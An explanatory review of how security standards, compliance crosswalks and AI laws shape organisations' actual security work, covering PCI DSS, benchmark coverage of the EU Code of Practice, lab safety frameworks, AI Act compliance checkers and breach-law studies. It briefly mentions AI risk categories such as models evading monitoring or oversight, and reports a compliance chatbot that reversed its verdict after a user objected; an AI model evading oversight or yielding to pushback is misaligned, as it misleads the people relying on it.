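PCI DSS applied only to the part of a network that handled card data. As the researchers read it, a company could pass with no security controls anywhere else. An attacker could then break into an unprotected office computer and try to reach the card data from there. They expected such attacks to be rare but to cause critical damage.

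Separating the card data is often good security in itself, since fewer machines can reach it. An outsider can't tell from the new network diagram whether the company wanted to protect the data or shorten the audit. If the company kept protecting the rest of the network afterwards, the redesign was probably an improvement. If it moved its security budget to the smaller audited area, that would be diversion.

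The NERC expert provides the closest thing to a first-hand case. CIP 007-6 requires facilities to keep 90 days of event logs, although skilled intruders can stay in a network for years. The obvious remedy is to send the logs to a separate machine with more storage, but the expert says most operators are unwilling to do this, partly because they could be fined over that machine too. Adding the machine would also give intruders another device to attack, so fear of fines may not be the deciding reason.

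### Trying to report a flaw

An established system for reporting software flaws gives each vulnerability a public number. The researchers tried to use it to report flaws in the standards, but the US government's computer emergency team replied that the numbers are for flaws in specific software. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the numbering system, said compliance documents were outside its remit. Auditors were using Publication 1075 to check individual firewall settings, but MITRE said nobody could reasonably take it as detailed enough to direct secure coding.

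The researchers contacted the IRS nine times over three months and received only automated replies. Some staff at the Department of Homeland Security wanted to help, but its external affairs office told them to stop communicating.

NIST was more receptive. Almost half of the concerns in Publication 1075 were in a section that the IRS had copied from old editions of NIST's catalogue of controls, which NIST had since updated twice. A crosswalk between the IRS document and the old catalogue would have shown an excellent match, even though both contained the same flaws.

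The card industry responded best. A member of its standards council passed the findings to the group drafting PCI DSS 4.0. The researchers were told that the draft already extended the standard's protections beyond the card-data segment, and that the group was considering all their points about ambiguous wording, though the published version may differ from the draft. The NERC expert promised to raise the findings with future working groups but expected the next revision to take years. The audit covered editions from 2014 and 2016, so individual findings may well be out of date. Slow revision is a more lasting problem, because a team that works only from the clauses has to wait for them to be fixed.

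### Starting from attacks

An auditor who looks for flaws in a standard's text may find ones that attackers never use. In *Closing the Chain*, Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025) started with attacks instead. They analysed 106 reports on three attacks that spread through widely used software (SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils), identified 114 techniques that the attackers had used, and matched these to 73 security tasks drawn from ten frameworks.

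Three tasks that would have helped against these attacks were missing from all ten frameworks. One of them, using environmental scanning tools, ranked fifth in the researchers' order of priority. An organisation could therefore adopt every task in every framework and still lack one of the most useful defences.

Hamer and colleagues found that NIST's framework for secure software development contained about half of the tasks that would have countered the techniques used in the SolarWinds attack. About half of the framework's own tasks countered none of those techniques, though they may stop other attacks. The study covered only three cases, all of them famous, but its result still supports the line-by-line audit with evidence of what attackers did.

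### Would two people make the same crosswalk?

If a team plans its work from a crosswalk, it matters whether another expert would have made the same one. No published study appears to have tested this by having several people build the same crosswalk independently and comparing the results, though a few studies come close.

In *Assessing the Accuracy of Legal Implementation Readiness Decisions*, Massey, Smith and colleagues gave participants a ready-made crosswalk linking 31 requirements for a medical records system to clauses of a US health privacy rule, and asked them to judge whether each requirement satisfied its clauses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.52 among three experts and 0.08 among 32 graduate students. The experts co-wrote the paper and had worked together before, so experts who didn't know each other might have agreed less.

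The experts initially disagreed on 12 of the 31 requirements. One required emailing patients whenever staff printed an emergency summary of their records. The crosswalk linked it to a clause on recording and examining activity. After some debate, the experts decided the link was a mistake, because notifying someone is neither recording nor examining.

The students mostly made the more dangerous mistake, which was to approve inadequate requirements. Judging by the published error rates, their majority vote approved 12 of the 15 requirements that the experts found inadequate. The students had never made such judgements before and had 45 minutes for the task. Their preparation was just under four hours of lectures on requirements engineering and compliance, plus a short tutorial. An engineer who receives a spreadsheet row from the compliance team may get less training than these students did.

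People agree more when they are experienced and the question is narrower. In *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026), two security researchers judged how fully two organisations' policies covered 1,007 NIST controls. Their agreement was 0.76 and 0.71 on a similar scale, and they mostly disagreed about whether coverage was full or partial. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), raters scored controls for AI systems from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one point 96.7% of the time. Some of their disagreements concerned controls, such as vulnerability scans, that a document described but nothing automatically enforced. These disagreements matter because symbolic compliance would be found among such controls.

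In *AppSec Core*, Farinha (2026), working alone, sorted the contents of many security standards under 75 objectives and compared the result with NIST's mappings. NIST separately publishes a list that pairs tasks in its software framework with matching items in other standards. If the two sets of mappings agreed, both halves of a NIST pair should fall under the same objective. They had the same main objective in 42.8% of 138 pairs, compared with 8.7% when Farinha shuffled the pairs at random. Farinha had used an earlier run of the check to correct some mappings, which probably raised the agreement.

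High agreement scores don't always show that a mapping is accurate. Farinha previously reported 100% and 97.46% agreement between an automated, similarity-based mapping and outside references. The test counted a match whenever two items shared any one of ten broad domains, and each item was typically linked to about half of them. Shuffling the pairs still produced scores of 98.2% and 97.3%, so Farinha no longer treats the original figures as validation.

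## Comparisons of AI safety tests and lab policies with legal texts

Mapping gets harder when the evidence for a clause is a test of an AI model. Most public tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers wrote many of them to compare models' abilities, years before any AI law, so a lab that needs evidence of safety has to decide which clauses they fit.

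*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how well six benchmarks cover the EU Code of Practice. The Code lists thirteen capabilities, which are things a model can do, such as using tools or evading human oversight. It also lists nine propensities, which are things a model tends to do, such as inventing facts or discriminating. The researchers collected 194,955 questions and had a language model label each with the capabilities and propensities it tests.

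### How the model sorted the questions

Specialists in AI safety, ethics and compliance labelled 597 of the questions by hand. Three language models then labelled the same questions, and the researchers chose the one that agreed best with the specialists, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its agreement score was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement. For capabilities, it found about three-quarters of the labels the specialists had assigned, and about a fifth of the labels it assigned were wrong.

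This check reveals little about how reliably the model recognises questions in rare categories. In the full run, the model found 31 questions on offensive hacking and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a sample of 597 would probably include none of them.

| What the question tests | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
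| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive hacking | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels. Prandi and colleagues describe them as shares of the questions relevant to the regulation, but dividing their counts by all the questions in each benchmark gives these averages. The averages weight every benchmark equally, whether it has 790 questions or 115,700.

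Hallucination's large share comes partly from a broad definition. The biggest benchmark, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The model labelled 88,648 of its questions as tests of hallucination, because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing something with making it up.

Some labels look doubtful. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. The model labelled 1,852 of them as tests of a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, and 1,852 as tests of hallucination. The first count seems more likely to reflect a quirk of the labelling model than the content of the questions.

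The Code focuses on four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so the researchers mapped them themselves. They counted questions on hallucination and bias as tests of harmful manipulation, which gave that risk 88.2% coverage, compared with 1.7% for CBRN weapons, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The 88.2% is a sum across labels, so it may count some questions twice, and only 642 questions (0.3% of the corpus) test manipulation, persuasion or deception directly. A lab that used the same reasoning could submit its MMLU score as evidence about manipulation.

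### What the labs test besides exams

The zeros are probably right for these six benchmarks, since answering a multiple-choice question can't show that a model is able to copy itself to another server. But the corpus can't support Prandi and colleagues' further inference that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities.

MMLU and BBQ, a test of social bias, supply about 89% of the questions. The researchers started from a list of benchmarks in the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. The list includes tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and marks both OpenAI and Anthropic as users, but the researchers left these tests out of the corpus. They say they excluded benchmarks with little direct relevance to safety, such as coding and mathematics tests, but that reason doesn't fit SecureBio's tests. They included Humanity's Last Exam, although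 none of the company documents mentioned it.

Labs also run safety tests that aren't sets of questions. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, gives examples in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with biological weapons work, and tested whether it could automate the steps of acquiring a pathogen. Prandi and colleagues know that outside groups such as METR run more specialised tests, but they reply that much of this work is confidential, so the public can't hold labs to it. Their complaint about public evidence is fair, but it doesn't show that labs neglect these risks.

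Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most powerful models to make more of this evidence public. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the required reports on models include the results of catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Many labs already publish a "system card" with each new model, describing its abilities and safety tests. To meet the California law, a 2026 system card has to cover much more than the MMLU and BBQ benchmarks.

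OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes risk assessments for hacking, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Its middle tier for loss of control includes models that can reliably evade monitoring, a capability close to one of the categories for which Prandi and colleagues found no questions. A published tier shows that a lab considers the risk, but it doesn't prove that the lab has a good test for it.

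Most of these benchmarks are also older than the Code, so they can't show whether the Code has changed anyone's testing. A lab that took the Code's list seriously would have to build tests for the capabilities that the benchmarks leave out. The mapping would then draw effort towards neglected risks, at least in a lab that didn't treat its MMLU score as sufficient.

### Tests chosen to fit the Code

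In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) started from the Code's four risks and looked for public benchmarks to match. They linked each benchmark to a specific harm and each harm to a risk. They then chose the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence and ran 1,188 items from 19 of them on 18 models.

Every company on their dashboard has a score for loss of control, from 75.4 for Anthropic to 25.2 for Mistral, where higher is safer. So there are public tests relevant to this risk. The researchers describe the category in terms of deception, power-seeking and misalignment, so the gaps on self-replication and automated AI research may remain. They also ran the tests themselves, so the results don't show how often labs use them.

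The pipeline scores a model only on rewritten questions, because the model may have memorised the originals. It rewrites each question in several ways, then places it in an invented work setting with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish a task. A human rater compared a sample of the rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. Items on manipulation were the least likely to do so. The language models that graded the answers agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

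The dashboard shows how much a score depends on the way someone adds up the results. If each item counts only at its worst result, scores fall by 14 to 37 points. A user can also choose how heavily to penalise a capable model:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the model's safety score, c is its general capability score, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 if w is 0, about 57 if w is 0.5, and 40 if w is 1. The law doesn't specify which of these results to enter in the spreadsheet. Emmerson and colleagues note that the law lists risks to assess but not the tests that would give meaningful evidence about them.

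They also asked 21 people to try the dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it didn't represent. A compliance officer who receives a single number from an engineer may have the same difficulty.

### Lab policies before and after the laws

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if they are dangerous. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025. The final version of the Code appeared in July 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 that September.

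*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, compares what the Code and SB 53 require. Companies that sign the Code must assess the four main risks it lists. SB 53 leaves out one of these, manipulation, but includes AI systems that autonomously commit murder, assault, extortion or theft. It also makes a large developer's framework binding, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

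| Lab | Risks in an earlier policy | Risks in a later document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | May 2026: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Anthropic | Version 2.2 of its voluntary policy: CBRN weapons, cyber operations, autonomous AI research | December 2025: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control |
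| Google DeepMind | February 2025: misuse, deceptive alignment | April 2026: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |

Manipulation is the clearest addition. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework in 2023, dropped it from the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and returned to the topic in the 2026 document, which it wrote to satisfy the Code and SB 53. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires measurable risk tiers for each risk a company identifies, but OpenAI has so far provided them only for the other three risks.

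Google DeepMind went further in its September 2025 framework, which set thresholds for harmful manipulation for the first time, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Its release two months after the final Code suggests a connection, but Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced the new version for Google, credited continuing work with outside experts.

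Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. The framework's December 2025 summary doesn't list manipulation among the risks, and SB 53 doesn't require it to. In all three cases, the lab's list of risks resembles the law it had most recently had to consider, though three labs are too few to rule out coincidence.

Other changes are mostly relabelling. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for a model that helps novices create known biological or chemical threats reappears almost word for word as a tier in 2026. Self-improvement was a separate category in 2025 and is now part of loss of control. OpenAI's definition of loss of control now includes SB 53's list of crimes, from murder to theft. The company's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which resembles the thresholds in US state bills. An engineer might run the same tests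 before and after these edits.

Google's security changes appear to require more work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, describes a higher standard for models that could be dangerous if misused. The standard adds background checks, teams that watch for insider threats and a response team on duty at all hours. The Code sets a similar minimum by requiring signatories to defend their models against insiders and outside groups that aren't states. Google's framework presents its measures as recommendations, so it doesn't show whether Google hired people to carry them out. Insider threats were also becoming more widely recognised, so Google may have raised its standard even without the Code.

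The governance section that Google added in the same version is much less detailed. It states that the company allocates responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems, but the reviewer points out that it doesn't name who makes which decisions or who can block a release. Measure 8.1 of the Code covers these responsibilities, and the section could fill that row of a crosswalk even though an outsider would learn almost nothing from it. The Code lets companies publish a summary of their framework, so Google may have given regulators more detail.

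None of the three labs appears to have dropped a risk because no clause covered it. Google merged misalignment, previously a separate area, with the risks of automated AI research. It also added thresholds for "significant" harm below its thresholds for severe harm. SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risks, so some of the work on these lower thresholds probably falls outside the law. Among smaller developers, Cohere's policy covers insecure code and child sexual exploitation, and NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination on a large scale. Neither law includes these in its main list of catastrophic or systemic risks.

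OpenAI and Anthropic each kept their older policy alongside the new compliance document. Both describe the older policy as the place for practices that may go beyond the law. The GovAI reviewer thinks the separation was unnecessary and welcomes Google's decision to keep one document. But having two documents makes diversion easier to look for, because outsiders can see which commitments the lab treats as legal duties. It would be a warning sign if a lab kept improving the binding document while the voluntary one stagnated.

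The fines may also affect how labs word their commitments, since a lab that can lose $1 million for breaking one has a reason to phrase it carefully. OpenAI's compliance document, for example, states that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle".

### Clauses written around existing practice

Some of these rules required little change because labs already did what the rules describe. *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the Code with the public documents of more than a dozen AI companies. The researchers found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's safety and security measures.

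A matching passage shows that a company had written down a similar measure, but not that the company carried it out or that the drafters took the idea from that document. Stelling and colleagues did not judge legal compliance. Even when five companies have matching passages, many others have none, so a measure that is routine at OpenAI may be new work for a smaller competitor.

The dates support the view that practice came first in some cases. By August 2024, every policy that METR studied had capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. The Code and SB 53 later included clauses on them. METR (2025) offers a template for a safety framework, last updated in August 2025, that draws mainly on the Code and partly on labs' existing policies. A company that uses the template will match the Code well, but lawmakers will have taken some of that wording from labs in the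 first place.

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals for advanced AI. It finds that the state bills closest to industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York don't include that requirement. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to California's SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. The final law only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

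According to Davis Wright Tremaine, SB 53 also treats developers as compliant with its reporting duty if their system cards already contain the required information. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, said it formalises practices that responsible labs already followed. This resembles legal endogeneity, since the regulated companies' documents helped to define compliance. Anthropic argues that the law stops labs from quietly abandoning these practices when competition intensifies. If so, SB 53 could reduce risk without causing anyone to build a new control.

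Some clauses go beyond existing practice. The Code covers manipulation, which most of the twelve policies in METR's comparison didn't. Illinois has made outside evaluation mandatory. The Code also requires outside evaluators for new models, except those similar to models already judged safe, and recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release. Researchers are most likely to see a law change a lab's work where clauses like these apply.

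No published study appears to isolate the effect of either the Code or SB 53 on what labs build. The labs revised their policies while their models were becoming much more capable, so they would have needed new tests anyway. Meta declined to sign the Code but still has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, which limits its use as a comparison. Labs also don't publish records of how their safety teams divide their time.

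### Websites that do the mapping

Companies without specialist lawyers can turn to online tools marketed as checking whether an AI system complies with the EU AI Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve of these tools, selected from an initial 45. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots and two analysed technical material such as benchmark results. One questionnaire had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

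The researchers invented six cases, including software that ranks job applicants, an email spam filter and a system that reads employees' emotions at work. They entered each case into the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. The average report length ranged from 46 to 1,023 words, depending on the tool.

The study doesn't give an accuracy rate because the right answer often depends on details of a system and its use, so the researchers didn't set a definitive legal answer for each case. They found clear mistakes and contradictions. One questionnaire treated any real-time biometric identification as a banned practice, although the ban concerns police use in public places. A chatbot classified a system as banned when the chatbot ran on one language model and as high-risk when it ran on a newer one. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from banned to high-risk after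 the user objected.

None of the twelve tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. A company that misunderstands "biometric identification" can therefore get a confident answer based on a wrong description of its system.

Ten of the tools covered the AI Act's bans and its rules for deciding whether a system is high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the main duties for high-risk systems, such as keeping logs. None of the six questionnaires that choose each question based on earlier answers covered these duties. A short questionnaire can sort systems into legal categories, but checking a company's logs or data requires evidence.

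The reports gave engineers little practical guidance. About 65% of sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13 to 23% in collections of mostly scientific text. Some caution is appropriate in legal advice, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Of 220 sentences examined that contained words such as "must", "should" or "need", 168 didn't give an instruction, and most of those simply stated a legal duty.

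Tao and colleagues didn't observe companies using the tools, so they can't show that anyone built the wrong safeguard because of them. A company that stopped at the report would often know its system's legal category, but its engineers would still have to work out what to build.

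## Statistical studies of laws that reward or require a control

Some laws require or reward specific technical controls. US breach notification laws make a company tell people when it loses their data, but many waive this duty if the company had encrypted the data. A hospital that buys encryption software can therefore avoid sending thousands of letters after a breach, but it gets no such exemption for training its nurses not to leave laptops in their cars.

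Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, tested whether hospitals that responded to this safe harbour lost less data. In one of their examples, from August 2006, someone stole a laptop containing the records of 28,400 patients from the vehicle of a nurse at a Detroit hospital. The hospital used encryption, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the laptop.

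### Using state laws to isolate the effect of encryption

Comparing hospitals with and without encryption would be misleading, because a hospital with more valuable data has more to lose and also more reason to encrypt. Miller and Tucker therefore used differences between state laws as what economists call an instrument. The instrument had to push hospitals to encrypt but have no other connection to data loss.

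By the end of 2008, 26 states had a blanket exception, which excused a company from notifying people about lost encrypted data even if the key had gone missing too. Other states excused the company only if the key was safe, or had no explicit exception for encryption, or had no breach law that covered hospitals. The model has two linked equations:

P(loss) = Φ(b × encryption + other factors)

P(encryption) = Φ(d × exception + other factors)

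Φ converts any number into a probability. The other factors include the hospital's size and finances, the state and the year. The coefficient d measures how strongly the exception encourages encryption, and b measures how encryption changes the chance of a loss. The model also allows for unmeasured traits that affect both encryption and losses. The exception appears only in the second equation, because Miller and Tucker assume it affects losses only by getting hospitals to encrypt.

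The data cover 4,325 hospitals, mostly larger ones, in each year from 2005 to 2008. An industry survey recorded whether each hospital used encryption. Volunteers at the Open Security Foundation collected reports of data losses from the news and freedom of information requests.

### More encryption and more reported losses

The safe harbour seems to have worked as an incentive. In states with a blanket exception, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% before the law to 52% after it. In states whose laws lacked one, it rose from 50% to 54%. After allowing for rounding, the rise was about nine percentage points larger in states with the exception. The full model also gives a positive estimate, 0.11, but the working paper doesn't make clear whether this means 11 percentage points or is a raw coefficient, which would equal about four points at most.

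Hospitals that adopted encryption did not have fewer publicised losses. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in a hospital's yearly chance of a publicised loss once it uses encryption. The main model uses the state laws, while the simpler model compares each hospital with itself over time. Asterisks mark estimates that the working paper reports as significant at the 1% level.

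| Type of loss | Average yearly chance | Main model | Simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.9% | +1.5* | +1.7* |
| Missing equipment | 0.7% | +0.3 | +0.7* |
| Theft | 0.8% | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Insider fraud | 0.4% | +0.1* | +0.7* |

The overall increase of 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9) is large compared with an average chance of 1.9%. The results by type are weaker. The rise in missing equipment is significant in the simpler model but not in the main one. The rise in insider fraud is marked as significant in both, but in the main model its printed standard error is larger than the estimate. The data contain only about 64 cases of fraud, and the simpler model's estimate is so high that it implies almost no fraud at hospitals without encryption. There were too few hacking cases to analyse separately.

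The main estimate applies to hospitals that encrypted because of the exception, not to those that would have encrypted anyway. A comparison of all hospitals that includes control variables but not the instrument gives an increase of only 0.4 points. Miller and Tucker suggest that hospitals that encrypt for a legal reward may do it less thoroughly than hospitals that want to protect their data.

### Could something else explain the result?

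Miller and Tucker tested whether the increase arose only because breach laws made losses easier for volunteers to find. When they removed 39 cases that had appeared in official online databases, the estimated increase fell only slightly, to 1.2 points. They also found more publicised losses in states with a safe harbour, although this exception should reduce publicity because a hospital with encryption doesn't have to notify anyone.

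They also checked whether the states differed in other ways. States that went on to pass breach laws had about the same rate of losses beforehand as states that didn't. The laws with blanket exceptions didn't seem weaker overall. They made companies spend slightly more on notification before a cap applied, an average of $232,000 compared with $211,000 under the other laws.

One check uses seven states whose breach laws exempted organisations already covered by federal health privacy rules, including hospitals. Hospitals there had no duty to notify, so a safe harbour for encrypted data shouldn't have affected whether they encrypted. Encryption rose by about the same amount in the exempting states with a safe harbour (7.9 points) as in those without one (7.4 points).

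But this check doesn't rule out the possibility that hospitals in states with the exception were catching up. They started 12 points behind in the main comparison, so they may have had more room to grow, while the two groups in the exempting states started only about three points apart.

### What Miller and Tucker measured and what they suggested

Miller and Tucker suggest that the safe harbour led hospitals to focus on encryption and neglect both access controls and the need for staff to be careful. Employees may take less care of a laptop if they think nobody else can read its data, and managers may worry less about who inside the hospital can open patient records. Miller and Tucker compare this to drivers who take more risks when they wear seat belts.

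This would be a clear case of diversion if the explanation is right, but they describe it as speculative, and they had no data on training, access controls or how security staff spent their time. Other explanations are possible. For example, a hospital that installs encryption might also start keeping a list of its laptops, and so notice more missing ones.

Their explanation would also cause a problem for their method. If the exception made hospitals that already had encryption less careful, it would increase losses without changing who encrypts. The model assumes this doesn't happen, so the estimated effect of encryption would include losses partly caused by the law. This matters less for judging the safe harbour itself, since the extra losses would count against it whether they came from more encryption or from less care.

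The survey asked only whether a hospital used encryption, so a hospital that had encrypted a single server would count the same as one that had encrypted every laptop. Data stolen from a hospital that reported using encryption could therefore have been unencrypted.

A publicised loss also doesn't always harm patients. If a nurse loses an encrypted laptop but keeps the password secret, the patients may be safe. Encryption could therefore protect patients even if hospitals lose more laptops, and Miller and Tucker think it very likely limits harm when someone steals data. But it can't do much about insider fraud, because a dishonest employee with access can read the records anyway.

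### A later test of the lost-key loophole

In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) used a measure closer to harm, the number of identity theft reports to the US Federal Trade Commission and its partners. Some states had closed the loophole in the encryption exception by requiring companies to disclose a breach of encrypted data if the key was also lost. Kesari compared each of these states with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar trend before the change. Closing the loophole was associated with 11.46% fewer reports, or about 16 fewer per 100,000 people.

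This suggests that a safe harbour works better if it covers the whole safeguard, including the key. A crosswalk entry that reads only "encryption" would leave out this difference.

But the size of the effect is hard to believe, because probably only a small share of identity theft starts with a breach in which criminals get both the encrypted data and the key. States that closed the loophole may also have improved consumer protection in other ways. Kesari's summary of the results gives no margins of error. People report only some identity thefts, and the data go back only to 2000, which leaves few years for matching the states that changed their laws early. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, which used ordinary regression and data up to 2015, found that encryption rules were associated with more identity theft.

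### Voluntary and mandated spending in hospitals

In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson studied whether security spending works as well under legal pressure. They separated investments that organisations made before any security failure from those they made after one. The sample covered 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's course summary, *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. They used a hazard model to estimate how quickly failures occurred and corrected for the fact that organisations chose their own approach.

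In one version of the analysis, Kwon and Johnson estimated spending from the price of each control and the size of the organisation. Each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower without legal pressure, but only about 1% lower with it. The estimated gap between these two effects is 0.032, with a standard error of 0.017, so it is only borderline significant. Spending after a failure had no clear effect in either case.

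Organisations under legal pressure may buy the controls a law specifies instead of studying their own threats, which is how the course summary from Temple University explains the result. The study didn't record how organisations chose their controls, so this explanation remains a guess.

In the same model, legal pressure was also associated with a 79% lower failure rate for organisations with no security spending. This apparent benefit shrinks as spending rises, which is mathematically the same interaction as before. It could mean that the law makes proactive spending less effective, or that organisations that already spend a lot have less to gain from the law. The second reading is consistent with the law prompting more effort at hospitals that had been doing little.

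Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, found more direct support for that reading in data from 243 hospitals. Compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations but had no effect in those with mature operations. The study measured how compliant the hospitals thought they were, so it doesn't show which legal requirements helped.

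In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) studied a federal programme that encouraged hospitals to adopt electronic health records and protect them. Hospitals had to attest that they met the programme's "meaningful use" standards. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that didn't, then compared how their breaches changed over time.

| Type of breach | Short term | Later |
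|---|---|---|
| External | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Accidental, internal | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, internal | No link found | No link found |

The temporary rise in accidents is a reason for caution about Miller and Tucker's results. Their data covered only four years, when many hospitals were adopting encryption. If staff need a year or two to get used to a new system, some of the extra losses might have disappeared later. However, the two studies' findings on malicious insiders differ, and a records programme changes much more than encryption.

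Two hospitals can also buy the same control and use it differently. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) argue that some hospitals adopt security practices more symbolically than others, and that this affects how much they benefit from their spending. A survey that counts controls would rate both kinds as equally secure.

### Laws that leave the choice of controls open

A law that requires a company to disclose breaches leaves it to choose which controls to build. If the embarrassment of a breach is enough of an incentive, the company can spend its money on whatever prevents the most breaches. Studies have reached conflicting results on whether this works.

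Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, compared states before and after they passed such laws, using breach records from 2005 to 2019. They found no decrease in the number of breaches or of records lost. The result held for different kinds of breach and law, and the estimates were precise enough that a large effect is unlikely. Identity theft fell in the years up to 2010, but not over the whole period.

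*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* also uses the different dates on which states passed their laws, but finds the opposite, that companies had significantly fewer breaches afterwards.

A disclosure law also changes the data that researchers use to judge it. If companies have fewer breaches but report a larger share of them, the number of known breaches might stay the same. Vaaler and Greenwood's data could therefore miss a real improvement. More complete reporting can't easily explain a finding that breaches fell, since it would make them look more common.

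Hospitals also seem to have fewer breaches when they join an exchange for sharing patient records. Sunil Wattal and colleagues studied more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2015 (Fox School of Business, *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?*). They found that joining an exchange cut the likelihood of a breach by 35%, and by more in states with security laws for exchanges. Hospitals that joined also adopted more security software. Outside requirements and additional security work therefore went together, though the exchanges' own rules may have mattered more than the laws.

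### Statutes that reward a whole framework

Legislators can avoid favouring a single control by rewarding companies that follow a complete framework. Ohio did this with its Data Protection Act, which took effect on 2 November 2018. According to the law firm Jones Day (2018), the act gives businesses an affirmative defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches. A company can still be sued, but it may escape liability if it proves that it met the law's conditions.

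To use this defence, the company must have created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Choi notes in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2025) that the first three of the six frameworks listed are NIST documents. A company that wants to use the defence has a strong reason to keep a crosswalk between its controls and the framework, which could help its lawyers in court.

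Utah's version is more flexible than Ohio's. A company can follow one of the same frameworks or design its own "reasonable security program" that meets certain requirements, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. It only has to show that it "reasonably complies" with its program. This gives engineers more freedom to work on risks that the frameworks miss, but leaves more for a court to decide.

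In *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected*, the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse warned that the Ohio law would encourage a race to the bottom and let companies avoid compensating victims. It argued that good security depends on current best practice and each company's needs. The model by Lee and colleagues supports part of this concern, since reducing a company's liability weakens its reason to go beyond the standard. Still, a small company that had never written a security programme might now write one.

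Researchers could test this by comparing the security budgets and controls of similar companies in Ohio and in states without a safe harbour, before and after 2018.

### AI laws in Texas and Colorado

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, as enacted in 2025, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including attempts to make its system misbehave. The defence also covers violations the company discovers through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI risks or a similar framework. This could reduce companies' reluctance to study hazards, which Coglianese and Lazer described.

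Colorado planned to give NIST's AI framework a larger role. Its 2024 AI Act required companies that used AI for important decisions about consumers to take "reasonable care". They could show this with a risk management programme consistent with the framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

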